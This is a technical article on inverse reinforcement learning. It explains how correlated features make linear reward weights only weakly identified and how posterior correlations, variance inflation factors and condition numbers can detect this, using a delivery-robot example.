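# Detecting weakly identified reward weights in linear inverse reinforcement learning

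## Linear rewards, demonstrations and weakly identified weights

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what an agent wants to achieve by finding a reward function that accounts for its behaviour, usually demonstrations by a person. A reward function scores each step of behaviour, and ordinary reinforcement learning takes it as given and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Engineers use the inverse method when a task such as driving is easier to show than to specify, and economists use closely related methods to estimate people's preferences. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes travellers prefer (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

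Many of these models write the reward as a weighted sum of a few named quantities. The fitted weights can misrepresent the demonstrator's priorities even when the fitted reward predicts the demonstrations very well. If two of the quantities rise and fall together, the demonstrations may determine how much the two matter together but barely constrain how that importance is divided between them. Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward that differs from the demonstrator's real one can be good enough for imitation, but not for learning the demonstrator's preferences.

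### The decision problem and the reward

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on s and a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position, its speed and the positions of nearby people, and the actions would be steering and speed commands.

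A feature is a named, measurable quantity of a state, an action or a whole trajectory, such as clearance from people. With the features stacked into a vector φ, a linear reward is

r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

and each number in w is a reward weight. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopted this form for tasks like driving, where a person may know which things matter and still struggle to write down how to trade them off.

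The feature expectations of a policy are the average discounted totals of each feature that it collects:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + …]

Since the reward is linear, the expected total reward of a policy π is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same expected reward under every w. A learner who matches the demonstrator's feature expectations will perform as well as the demonstrator without knowing w, so successful imitation does not confirm the weights.

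Early work assumed a perfect demonstrator. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set is always large and includes the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal.

### From noisy choices to a posterior

People make mistakes, so later methods assume a demonstrator who chooses better actions more often, but not always. Let Q(s, a; w) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, when the weights are w. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on the likelihood

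P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q(s, a; w)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; w))

where the sum runs over every action b open to the demonstrator. This is the softmax function. The rationality parameter β expresses confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. At β = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

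Ramachandran and Amir further assume that the demonstrator is pursuing reward, as opposed to exploring, and keeps to one policy throughout. The observed choices are then independent of each other once w is given, and their probabilities multiply. Bayes' rule turns a prior distribution P(w) and a set D of observed state-action pairs into the posterior, the distribution over weight vectors after seeing the demonstrations:

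P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D) ∝ P(w) × ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, w)

The original paper puts the prior on a separate reward for every state. Putting it on a few feature weights is the same approach with fewer parameters. The normalizing constant P(D) is hard to compute, so the method samples from the posterior with an algorithm that needs only the ratio of the densities at two points.

The paper uses a small example to argue for reporting a whole distribution over rewards. In a problem with four states, the demonstrator keeps returning to one of them. A high reward in that state would explain the behaviour, but so would a high reward in one of two other states, because the action taken in the first state sometimes leads to either of them. Reporting only one of these explanations would be arbitrary.

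Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given a complete optimal policy, returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards close to zero. So a method with no stated prior may still have an implicit one, which strongly influences the estimated reward when data are limited.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the softmax to whole trajectories. If f(ζ) is the total of each feature along a trajectory ζ, then in a world where actions have certain outcomes

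P(ζ | w) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the numerator over all possible trajectories. The formula comes from a principle about ignorance. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, and this one has the highest entropy among them, meaning that it commits to nothing beyond that match. Ziebart and colleagues fit w by maximum likelihood. The slope of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated average of the features minus the model's average, so the search stops when the two agree. The result is one weight vector with no distribution around it, although nothing prevents an analyst from multiplying the same likelihood by a prior to obtain a posterior.

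The two likelihoods can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. At the first junction, the action-level model splits the probability evenly between two turnings, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The trajectory-level model gives each route a third. In practice, the difference in predictive accuracy can be small. On journeys by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the most likely route under the trajectory-level model shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 77.3% for the action-level model, a statistically significant difference.

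There is also some doubt about what the noise represents. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as error. Rawat and Rust show that economists derive a nearly identical softmax by assuming a demonstrator who never errs but has reasons the observer cannot see.

### What perfect data leave open

Suppose the observer knew the demonstrator's policy exactly, as if from endless demonstrations. Parts of the reward would still be out of reach.

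One of them is overall scale. Doubling w doubles every Q, and halving β then restores the original choice probabilities, so behaviour determines only the product of β and w. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong value of β only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Under the softmax model, no other mistake about the demonstrator is guaranteed to preserve that ranking. Researchers commonly set β = 1, in which case the size of the weights reflects both strength of preference and consistency of choice. A careless driver with strong preferences and a meticulous driver with mild ones can then end up with the same weights. Ratios between weights within one fit don't have this problem.

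Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change the reward without changing behaviour. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. When these terms are discounted and summed along a trajectory, they cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The shaping therefore changes the return of every policy equally, and behaviour stays the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much freedom this leaves. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, an unrestricted reward consists of 5,000 numbers, but the policy supplies only 4,000 independent ones because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves one free number per state. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always set the reward equal to the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities,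 and this "estimate" fits the behaviour perfectly whatever the true reward is.

A linear reward with a few features removes most of this freedom, because most shaping terms are not weighted sums of the chosen features. An exception can arise when one of a robot's features is progress towards its destination. If every trip has the same start and end points and rewards are not discounted, every completed route has the same total progress, so the weight on progress can take any value without changing the likelihood of any route.

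Cao and colleagues recover the policy by counting how often each action follows each state, which requires every state to keep recurring. Features also help with states that the demonstrator never visits, since a weight learned in one corridor applies in the next. But demonstrations provide evidence about a feature's weight only if the feature varies among the options the demonstrator had. A driver who passes a staircase every day and never takes it provides evidence about stairs, because the staircase option appears in the denominator of the softmax. If the building has no stairs, the posterior for that weight is just the prior.

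Shaping does no harm as long as the robot stays in the environment of the demonstrations, because rewards that differ only by shaping rank all policies the same way there. Skalse and Abate show that this guarantee fails if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly. Their worst cases involve rewards that can take any value on any transition, whereas a reward with two weights can differ from the true reward in far fewer ways. Such changes can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the same demonstrator under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant.

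### The delivery robot

A weight can be unreliable even without any of these ambiguities. Suppose a robot has to learn from human drivers how to carry parcels through places where people walk. It receives 50 demonstration trajectories, each scored on two features, clearance from people and slowness. Both features have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation across the trajectories is 0.98 because careful drivers both keep their distance from people and slow down. Fitting the trajectory-level likelihood with β = 1 gives weights of 0.9 for clearance and 0.3 for slowness.

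Taken at face value, weights of 0.9 for clearance and 0.3 for slowness mean that the drivers care three times as much about keeping their distance as about going slowly. In the model, one extra standard deviation of clearance makes a route about 2.5 times as likely, and one extra standard deviation of slowness makes it about 1.35 times as likely, if the other feature stays the same. But the 50 trajectories contain hardly any pairs in which only one feature changes. To separate the two, an observer would need to see drivers go fast with plenty of room or slowly while close to people, and careful drivers seldom do either. A driver with the two weights swapped would have produced much the same set of routes. The demonstrations are therefore good evidence that these drivers value the careful style as a whole, but poor evidence about which of the two features they value.

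The distinction starts to matter when the two features favour different routes. Suppose the robot can either crawl through a crowded corridor or take a quick detour around it. With the fitted weights it would lean towards the detour, and with the swapped weights towards crawling past people at close range.

### Exact and weak identification

If slowness were always exactly equal to clearance in this example, the likelihood would depend only on the sum of the two weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would not change the likelihood. However many trajectories of this kind we collected, the posterior would keep the shape of the prior along any line where the sum is constant. This is exact non-identification, which also affects the weight on progress and the weight on unseen stairs.

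At a correlation of 0.98, the likelihood has a single peak, and enough data of the same kind would eventually locate both weights. With 50 trajectories, however, the weights are only weakly identified, because the peak is so flat in one direction that the estimate depends heavily on the prior and on the few routes in which the features diverged. This weak direction is a combination of weights that can change with little effect on the likelihood. It corresponds to a small eigenvalue of the information matrix, which is the curvature of the log-likelihood in the weights. A credible set, a set of weight vectors that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, would be long in that direction. If the correlation were near zero, 50 trajectories would include many routes that were slow but close to people, or fast but far from them, and the data would constrain each weight much more tightly.

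Most of the theory separates exact failure of identification from all other cases. *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) uses linear algebra to characterise several notions of identifiability and uses known features to improve identifiability. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) derives a test for linear rewards when two experts act in different environments. The test assumes that no feature is a weighted sum of the others, and checks whether a matrix built from the transition probabilities and the features has a high enough rank, meaning enough independent columns.

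This kind of test has only two outcomes, pass or fail, and the delivery robot's two features meet the independence requirement as easily as two unrelated features would. Rolland and colleagues warn that rank is very sensitive to small perturbations. They are concerned with estimated transition probabilities, but measured features have the same problem, because a little sensor noise is enough to make two identical features count as independent. To judge the weights 0.9 and 0.3, an analyst needs to know how close the demonstrations come to failing the test, which rank does not measure.

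## How correlated features stretch the posterior into a ridge

The eigenvalues of the information matrix measure how well the demonstrations identify the reward weights, because they can be close to zero without reaching it. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the information matrix for the trajectory-level likelihood is a covariance matrix of features multiplied by the number of demonstrations.

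### Curvature as a covariance

Take n demonstrations ζ₁, …, ζₙ that all start from the same state, and set β = 1. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(w) = w·f(ζ₁) + … + w·f(ζₙ) − n log Z(w)

The demonstrations appear only in terms that are linear in w, and linear terms have no curvature, so all the curvature comes from log Z(w). The first derivative of log Z(w) is E_w[f(ζ)], the average feature totals that the model predicts. The second derivative is the covariance matrix of those totals. The information matrix is minus the second derivative of ℓ(w), so

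I(w) = n Cov_w[f(ζ)]

With any other β, the right-hand side gains a factor of β².

The curvature along a unit vector v is vᵀI(w)v = n Var_w[v·f(ζ)], which is n times the variance of the features' sum weighted by v. For the delivery robot, the difference between the two weights is hard to learn because clearance minus slowness barely varies from route to route.

The covariance in this formula is computed over the routes that the model predicts, not the routes in the data. Fitting w makes the predicted and observed averages agree, but it does not necessarily make the covariances agree. In large samples, the covariances also agree if the model of the demonstrator is right. The robot example assumes the model is right, so the observed correlation of 0.98 can be used in place of the predicted one.

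If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the weights are not identified along its eigenvector. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the directions with zero curvature are the same at every weight vector w, so an analyst can find them before fitting the model, for instance by computing the curvature with all weights set to zero. Small nonzero eigenvalues are harder to check in advance because they change with w, which determines which routes are probable.

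### The normal approximation

Near its peak ŵ, the log-posterior is approximately quadratic:

log P(w | D) ≈ constant − ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ Λ (w − ŵ), where Λ = Λ₀ + I(ŵ)

Here Λ₀ is the precision matrix (the inverse covariance matrix) of a normal prior. Exponentiating the quadratic gives a normal distribution with mean ŵ and precision Λ, called the Laplace approximation. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives code for it in a model with weights on temperature and gravity. The code adds up one matrix per data point, adds the prior precision, inverts the total, and uses the square roots of the inverse's diagonal entries as the uncertainties of the weights.

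### The robot's posterior

With a flat prior, Λ₀ is zero and all the precision comes from the demonstrations. The two features have variance 1 and covariance 0.98, so the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix are the normalized sum and difference, with eigenvalues 1 + 0.98 and 1 − 0.98. Multiplying each eigenvalue by the 50 trajectories gives the posterior precision along its eigenvector, and the posterior standard deviation in that direction is one over the square root of the precision.

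| Combination of weights | Eigenvalue | Posterior precision | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (clearance + slowness) / √2 | 1.98 | 99 | 0.10 |
| (clearance − slowness) / √2 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.00 |

The posterior is a ridge ten times as long as it is wide, and most of each weight's variance comes from the long direction. Any weighted sum of jointly normal quantities is normal, with a variance that follows from their covariance matrix. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rule to turn a normal distribution over action values into one over rewards. Each weight here is the sum or the difference of the two combinations in the table, divided by √2, so its variance is ½(1/99 + 1) = 0.505 and its standard deviation is 0.71. The covariance between the weights is ½(1/99 − 1) = −0.495, so their correlation is −0.98.

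The posterior correlation is negative because either weight can account for the same behaviour. The demonstrations fix the sum of the weights at about 1.2, so a larger weight on clearance requires a smaller one on slowness. If the analyst had recorded speed instead of slowness, the same demonstrations would have given a feature correlation of −0.98, fitted weights of 0.9 and −0.3, and a posterior correlation of +0.98. The sign depends on how the analyst coded the features, so only the size of the correlation matters for identification.

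Swapping the fitted weights of 0.9 and 0.3 moves them a distance of 0.85 along the ridge and, under the quadratic approximation, reduces the likelihood to 70% of its maximum. Moving the same distance across the ridge, to weights of 0.3 and −0.3, reduces it to less than a trillionth of the maximum.

Because both weights are unknown, the analyst has to invert the whole information matrix to find the standard deviation of each. Looking only at the diagonal can hide the ridge. Each diagonal entry is 50, which gives a standard deviation of 1/√50 = 0.14 for one weight if the other is already known. Inverting the whole matrix gives a standard deviation five times as large.

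The ridge also explains how a robot can imitate well with poor weights. Moving the weights one posterior standard deviation in either the weak or the strong direction changes the predicted distribution over routes by the same small amount, about 0.01 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The move is ten times as long in the weak direction because the predictions are much less sensitive to the weights there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this link between predictions and curvature-weighted error holds near the best fit for linear rewards generally. They also prove a lower bound on the weighted error of any estimator, which their own estimator matches in deterministic worlds up to constant and logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm for fitting the weights would not remove the ridge.

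Adding more demonstrations of the same kind reduces the uncertainty slowly. To bring the standard deviation in the weak direction down from 1.00 to 0.10, the analyst would need 5,000 trajectories instead of 50. More varied demonstrations would achieve this with far fewer trajectories. If the correlation were 0.5, the smaller eigenvalue would be 0.5 instead of 0.02, and 50 trajectories would constrain the difference as tightly as 1,250 of the original kind.

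The prior influences the posterior most along the ridge, where the data are least informative. A normal prior with standard deviation 1 on each weight adds 1 to the precision in both directions, raising it from 99 to 100 across the ridge and from 1 to 2 along it. The prior then supplies 1% of the precision across the ridge and half of the precision along it.

### Choices one action at a time

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood scores single actions instead of whole routes, but it produces ridges in much the same way. Let μ(s, a) be the feature expectations that follow action a in state s if the demonstrator acts optimally afterwards. Then Q(s, a; w) = w·μ(s, a), and the softmax gives a linear equation for each pair of actions:

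log [P(a | s, w) / P(b | s, w)] = β w·[μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)]

Stacking these equations gives a linear system for w. Each row of its design matrix is the difference between the feature expectations that follow two actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) uses such a system for one-shot games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds by softmax. The responder's weights are uniquely determined only if the matrix has as many linearly independent rows as there are weights. A single state with k actions provides at most k − 1 independent rows.

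Each recorded choice in state s contributes β² times the covariance of μ(s, a) over the actions the demonstrator might have taken. With two actions, one of which has probability p, the contribution is

β² p(1 − p) [μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)] [μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)]ᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when the demonstrator picks one action 99% of the time, so near-certain choices add little information. *RewardUQ* (2026), which covers rewards learned from comparisons between language models' answers, gives the same weighting and notes that some researchers drop it so that updating the matrix takes little computation. Without the factor, near-certain choices get as much weight as even ones.

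When two features are strongly correlated, a small error in the recorded choice frequencies can greatly change the solution of the linear system. Suppose a driver in a corridor can hurry past people, slow down or crawl. The feature expectations for clearance and slowness are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2.1), respectively. Comparing the second and third actions with the first gives the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2.1), which are independent but nearly parallel. With true weights of 0.9 for clearance and 0.3 for slowness, and β = 1, the driver crawls 72.4% of the time. If the analyst records 74.4% instead, with the odds between the other two actions unchanged, the estimated weights become −0.1 for clearance and 1.3 for slowness. Even with 500 recorded choices, the standard error of that frequency is about two percentage points, as large as the error in this example.

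At a junction with a side door, the same driver might choose between hurrying past, taking a quick detour and waiting beside people until they move on. The feature expectations are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the rows are now (2, 0) and (0, 2). The same error of 0.1 in the second log-odds moves the weight on slowness from 0.3 to 0.35 and doesn't change the weight on clearance.

The features, the driver and the weights are the same in the corridor and at the junction. The matrices differ because their rows depend on where actions lead, and the driver chooses between different consequences in each place. The two features could have a low correlation across the whole building, yet every decision in the corridor would still be between more of both and less of both. Unlike the junction matrix, the corridor matrix is ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the choice frequencies become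 large errors in the weights.

Other people's behaviour can have the same effect as walls and doors. Bergerault and colleagues simulate rangers who choose a patrol and poachers who respond to it. The poachers' options have different average features under each patrol, so the design matrix changes whenever the rangers change their strategy. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that in some games, no number of observed responses to one fixed strategy is enough to guarantee a good strategy for the side in the rangers' role.

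*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of varied environments on small random decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions, which shared the demonstrator's reward but differed in their transition probabilities. After 100 demonstrations, the worst-case loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.18 for a reward learned in one environment and 0.03 for a reward learned by cycling through ten diverse ones. The features are indicators for individual states and actions, so part of the failure in the single environment is exact non-identification, not a ridge. In a separate test with mazes, the paper's algorithm for choosing informative environments often picked mazes that nobody could solve. A demonstrator who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which is evidence that the reachable squares are equally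 rewarding.

### When luck spreads the features

When outcomes are random, the covariance of the observed features no longer equals the information per demonstration. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour distinguish the two quantities for a model closely related to softmax-on-Q, in which the demonstrator plans for its later choices also being random. When outcomes are deterministic, this model reduces to the trajectory-level likelihood.

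Let μ(s, a) now stand for the expected features under the demonstrator's own noisy policy. At each step, two things can push a trajectory's feature total away from its average. The demonstrator may choose an action with higher or lower μ(s, a) than the policy's average in that state. The paper calls this difference the feature advantage. Then the world may deliver a better or worse next state than that action leads to on average. The total deviation is the sum of all these surprises, and since each has mean zero given everything that came before it, surprises at different steps are uncorrelated and their covariances add:

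Cov[f(ζ)] = Σ_act + Σ_dyn

Σ_act adds up the covariance of the feature advantages over all steps, and Σ_dyn does the same for the world's surprises. The probabilities of the next states do not depend on w, so they drop out when the log-likelihood is differentiated. Only the actions provide evidence about the weights, and the expected information is

I(w) = n β² Σ_act

Here β is the rationality parameter, the inverse of the paper's temperature. Luck can still help indirectly, by bringing the demonstrator into states where its choices reveal more about the reward weights, but Σ_act includes that benefit.

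Suppose the robot's drivers make choices that give Σ_act variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.98. Pedestrians then step closer or block the way at random, which adds independent noise of variance 1 to both clearance and slowness. The observed features now have a correlation of only 0.49, and their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 2.98 and 1.02. An analyst who multiplies these eigenvalues by 50 would report a standard deviation of 0.14 in the weak direction and conclude that the demonstrations separate the two weights well. But the noise does not change the information matrix, so the correct standard deviation is still 1.00.

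This mistake is built into some likelihoods. The version of the trajectory-level formula that Cao and colleagues write out for random transitions multiplies exp(w·f(ζ)) by the transition probabilities along the route and divides by a single constant. Differentiating its logarithm twice gives the full covariance, including the variation due to luck. Such a formula generally makes lucky routes more probable than the transition probabilities allow, as if the demonstrator could influence the pedestrians' movements.

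Differences between starting points can mislead in the same way. If some trips begin in a crowded hall and others in an empty one, clearance will vary between trips whatever the driver prefers. Villin and colleagues therefore count randomness in the initial state as part of the dynamics noise. An analyst with many routes should compute the covariance separately for each pair of starting point and destination, then add up the results.

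The noise also affects the estimate itself if the analyst fits the weights by matching average features, as the min-max method in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does. At β = 1, the large-sample covariance of that estimate is

(1/n) Σ_act⁻¹ (Σ_act + Σ_dyn) Σ_act⁻¹

For the robot among random pedestrians, this gives a standard deviation of 7.1 in the weak direction, compared with 1.00 for maximum likelihood. The large-sample formula is inaccurate with 50 trajectories and so much uncertainty, but the noisy averages clearly make the estimate of the difference too imprecise to be useful.

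Maximum likelihood avoids this loss of precision but is harder to compute. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, two actions and two steps in which the negative log-likelihood of one demonstration is 1.29 at one weight vector, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the negative log-likelihood is not convex and a search can get stuck at the wrong solution. Feature matching remains convex. It is still an open question whether any method can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute in random environments, even for small problems.

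To compute the information matrix Σ_act, the analyst first solves for the softmax policy at the fitted weights. They then compute the feature expectations after each action, subtract the policy's average in that state, and average the outer products of these differences, called advantages, over simulated trajectories. Villin and colleagues point out that the advantages require only one policy evaluation, so this takes little computation compared with fitting the reward.

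### Where the normal approximation breaks down

The Laplace approximation treats the curvature at the peak as if it applied everywhere. With few demonstrations, the posterior extends into regions where the curvature is different. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the curvature changes by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, within a distance of 1/(βB) from the peak, where B is a bound on the summed feature advantages of any trajectory. The number of demonstrations that guarantees an estimate within the region where this bound holds is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue. All else equal, the guarantee takes 50 times as many demonstrations with an eigenvalue of 0.02 as with an eigenvalue of 1. This is a sufficient condition, so the approximation may work with fewer. The curvature also changes slowly along a ridge, because the features hardly vary there.

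Near-deterministic demonstrators cause a different problem, because a demonstrator who almost never deviates reveals which action is better but not by how much. For a choice between two actions whose values differ by 1, the information is proportional to β²p(1 − p), which is 0.20 at β = 1, peaks at about 0.44 near β = 2.4 and drops to 0.005 at β = 10. Some consistency therefore makes preferences easier to infer, but too much makes them harder. If the demonstrator always picks the better action, scaling up the weights keeps improving the fit, so the likelihood has no peak and a flat prior gives no proper posterior. The theoretical guarantee that Bergerault and colleagues prove can also require a lot of data, since the initial number of observations it needs grows exponentially with β times the largest allowed size of the weight vector.

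In the original softmax-on-Q likelihood, the optimal behaviour behind the Q-values can also switch abruptly as w changes. At such a switch, μ(s, a) jumps and the log-likelihood has a kink, so a quadratic fitted on one side may be wrong on the other.

Some methods handle the scale ambiguity by fixing the weight vector's length at 1. With two weights, the posterior then lies on a circle, while the robot's ridge follows the straight line where the weights add up to about 1.2. The line crosses the circle twice, near (0.97, 0.23) and (0.23, 0.97). With β still equal to 1, the likelihood peaks near both points and falls between them to less than half the height of the lower peak. A normal approximation around the first peak would leave out the second and give a fairly precise preference for clearance, even though the reverse preference fits almost as well.

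Sampling from the posterior avoids the assumption of normality, but the ridge can make sampling slow. A random-walk sampler needs steps of about 0.1 to stay on the robot's ridge. The distance it covers is proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so it needs around 100 steps to move one standard deviation along the ridge. A short run can therefore stay near its starting point and make the weights look much better identified than they are.

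## Posterior correlations, variance inflation factors and condition numbers

An analyst who has the information matrix, or enough posterior samples to estimate a covariance matrix, can measure the ridge directly. Most of the measures come from linear regression, where correlated predictors make the coefficients hard to estimate separately. They also apply to reward weights because their formulas need only a covariance matrix or its inverse.

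### Definitions and the robot's values

Let Σ be the posterior covariance matrix of the weights. The posterior correlation between two weights is

corr(wᵢ, wⱼ) = Σᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢᵢ Σⱼⱼ)

For the delivery robot, the posterior correlation between the two weights is −0.495/0.505 = −0.98. A value close to −1 or +1 means that learning one weight would also reveal the other quite precisely.

The variance inflation factor is how many times larger a weight's variance is than it would be if its feature were uncorrelated with the others:

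VIFⱼ = 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

Here Rⱼ² is the share of feature j's variance that a linear regression on the other features can predict. With only two features, Rⱼ² is their squared correlation, so both of the robot's weights have a factor of 1/(1 − 0.98²), or about 25. The standard deviation grows by the square root of that, from 0.14 to 0.71. An equivalent formula needs no regression:

VIFⱼ = Iⱼⱼ × (I⁻¹)ⱼⱼ

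The diagonal entry Iⱼⱼ is the precision of weight j when the analyst knows the other weights, and (I⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is its variance when all the weights are unknown. For the robot, the product of these two quantities is 50 × 0.505, again about 25.

The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. The robot's feature matrix has one row per trajectory and one column per feature, with each column's average subtracted. The information matrix has eigenvalues 99 and 1, so its condition number is 99. The feature matrix's singular values are the square roots of those eigenvalues, so its condition number is √99 ≈ 9.95, which is also the ratio of the ridge's length to its width.

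All these values assume a flat prior. An informative prior improves them without adding any evidence from the demonstrations. If each of the robot's weights has a normal prior with standard deviation 0.3, the posterior correlation weakens to −0.80, the variance inflation factor falls to 2.8 and the condition number on the feature-matrix scale falls to 3.0. Diagnostics computed from the information matrix alone measure what the demonstrations contribute. An analyst who has only posterior samples and a normal prior can estimate this matrix by inverting the sample covariance and subtracting the prior precision.

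### Where the cutoffs come from

*A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors* (O'Brien, 2007) reports that many researchers treat a variance inflation factor of 10, or even 4, as a sign of serious collinearity. A factor of 10 means that the other features explain 90% of a feature's variance. *Examining Collinearities* (Shabuz and Garthwaite, 2023) notes that no theory supports any particular threshold.

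The cutoffs for condition numbers come from simulations that Belsley, Kuh and Welsch ran for their 1980 book *Regression Diagnostics*. Adkins, Waters and Hill summarise the resulting guidelines in *Collinearity Diagnostics in gretl* (2015): values up to 10 indicate weak near-dependencies among the predictors, 10 to 30 moderately strong ones, 30 to 100 strong ones, and more than 100 very strong ones. Analysts usually start to worry at 30.

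The robot's variance inflation factor of 25 is well above the usual cutoff of 10, but its condition number of 9.95 is well below the cutoff of 30 and falls in the "weak" range. The results differ because the two cutoffs correspond to very different correlations. With two features scaled to equal variance, each diagnostic can be computed from the other, since VIF = (κ + 1/κ)²/4, where κ is the condition number of the feature matrix.

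| Correlation between the features | Variance inflation factor | Condition number, feature matrix | Condition number, information matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 0.949 | 10 | 6.2 | 38 |
| 0.98 | 25 | 9.95 | 99 |
| 0.9978 | 225 | 30 | 900 |
| 0.9998 | 2,500 | 100 | 10,000 |

When two features have a condition number of 30, the standard deviation of each weight is 15 times what it would be without the correlation, so a threshold of 30 is too lenient for a pair of reward weights that people intend to interpret.

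The same mismatch occurs in real data. In *Where's Waldo?*, Friendly and Kwan analyse the fuel economy of 406 cars. Engine size has a variance inflation factor of 20, but the largest condition number is only 11. They still treat the link between engine size and number of cylinders as a real near-dependency.

Some writers take the square root of the eigenvalue ratio and others do not. Shabuz and Garthwaite use the plain ratio, with cutoffs of 100 for moderate to strong collinearity and 1,000 for severe. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch take the square root, so these cutoffs become 10 and about 32 on their scale. *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models* (García-García, Bazán Guzmán and Salmerón-Gómez, 2026), which reviews 120 applications, states the conversion backwards in one passage. Confusing the two scales can reverse an analyst's conclusion. The robot's ratio of 99 is above a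 cutoff of 30, but its square root, 9.95, is below it.

None of these diagnostics depends on the number of demonstrations, so no cutoff on them can establish whether a weight is precise enough. With 5,000 trajectories instead of 50, the robot's posterior correlation, variance inflation factor and condition number would stay the same, but the standard deviation of each weight would fall from 0.71 to 0.07. O'Brien makes this point with hypothetical regressions. One has 100 observations and a variance inflation factor of 1.25, and its coefficient is 3.0 standard errors from zero. Another has 1,585 observations, a better overall fit and a variance inflation factor of 40, and its coefficient is 7.35 standard errors from zero. Rejecting the second result because of its high variance inflation factor would mean discarding the more precise estimate.

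*Overcoming the inconsistences of the variance inflation factor* (Salmerón-Gómez, García-García and García-Pérez, 2020) gives an example of harmful collinearity, using only 17 years of data on American mortgage debt. The variance inflation factors for consumption, income and consumer credit are between 189 and 590. Together, the three predictors explain 92% of the variation in debt, yet none of their coefficients is statistically distinguishable from zero.

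### Naming the weights in a weak direction

A condition number measures only the worst direction. To see how many weak directions there are and which weights they involve, Belsley, Kuh and Welsch compute a condition index for every eigenvalue λₖ of the scaled matrix:

ηₖ = √(λ₁ / λₖ)

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The condition number is the largest of these indexes. They then divide up the variance of each weight among the eigenvectors. If vⱼₖ is the entry for weight j in the k-th eigenvector of the feature correlation matrix, then

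VIFⱼ = vⱼ₁²/λ₁ + vⱼ₂²/λ₂ + …

and the variance-decomposition proportion for weight j and direction k is

πₖⱼ = (vⱼₖ²/λₖ) / VIFⱼ

These proportions add up to 1 for each weight. Suppose the robot's reward also includes battery use, which is uncorrelated with clearance and slowness. The full table is then:

| Condition index | Clearance | Slowness | Battery use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
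| 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The usual rule is to look for two or more weights that each have at least half of their variance in the row of a large condition index. In the last row, clearance and slowness each have 99% of their variance, and battery use has none. Adkins and colleagues suggest that finding the unaffected coefficients may be the most important part of the procedure. An analyst who cares only about the weight on battery use can ignore this ridge.

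Correlations between pairs of features can miss collinearity that variance inflation factors and condition numbers detect. Shabuz and Garthwaite describe 23 years of sales data from one firm with five predictors. No two predictors have a correlation stronger than 0.5, but four of them have variance inflation factors between 26 and 44. These four are advertising and promotion spending in the current and previous years, and a weighted sum of them barely changes. The direction of that sum has the largest condition index, 15 (234 as an eigenvalue ratio), and accounts for between 97% and 99% of the variance of each of the four coefficients, compared with 1% for the coefficient of the fifth predictor, sales expenses.

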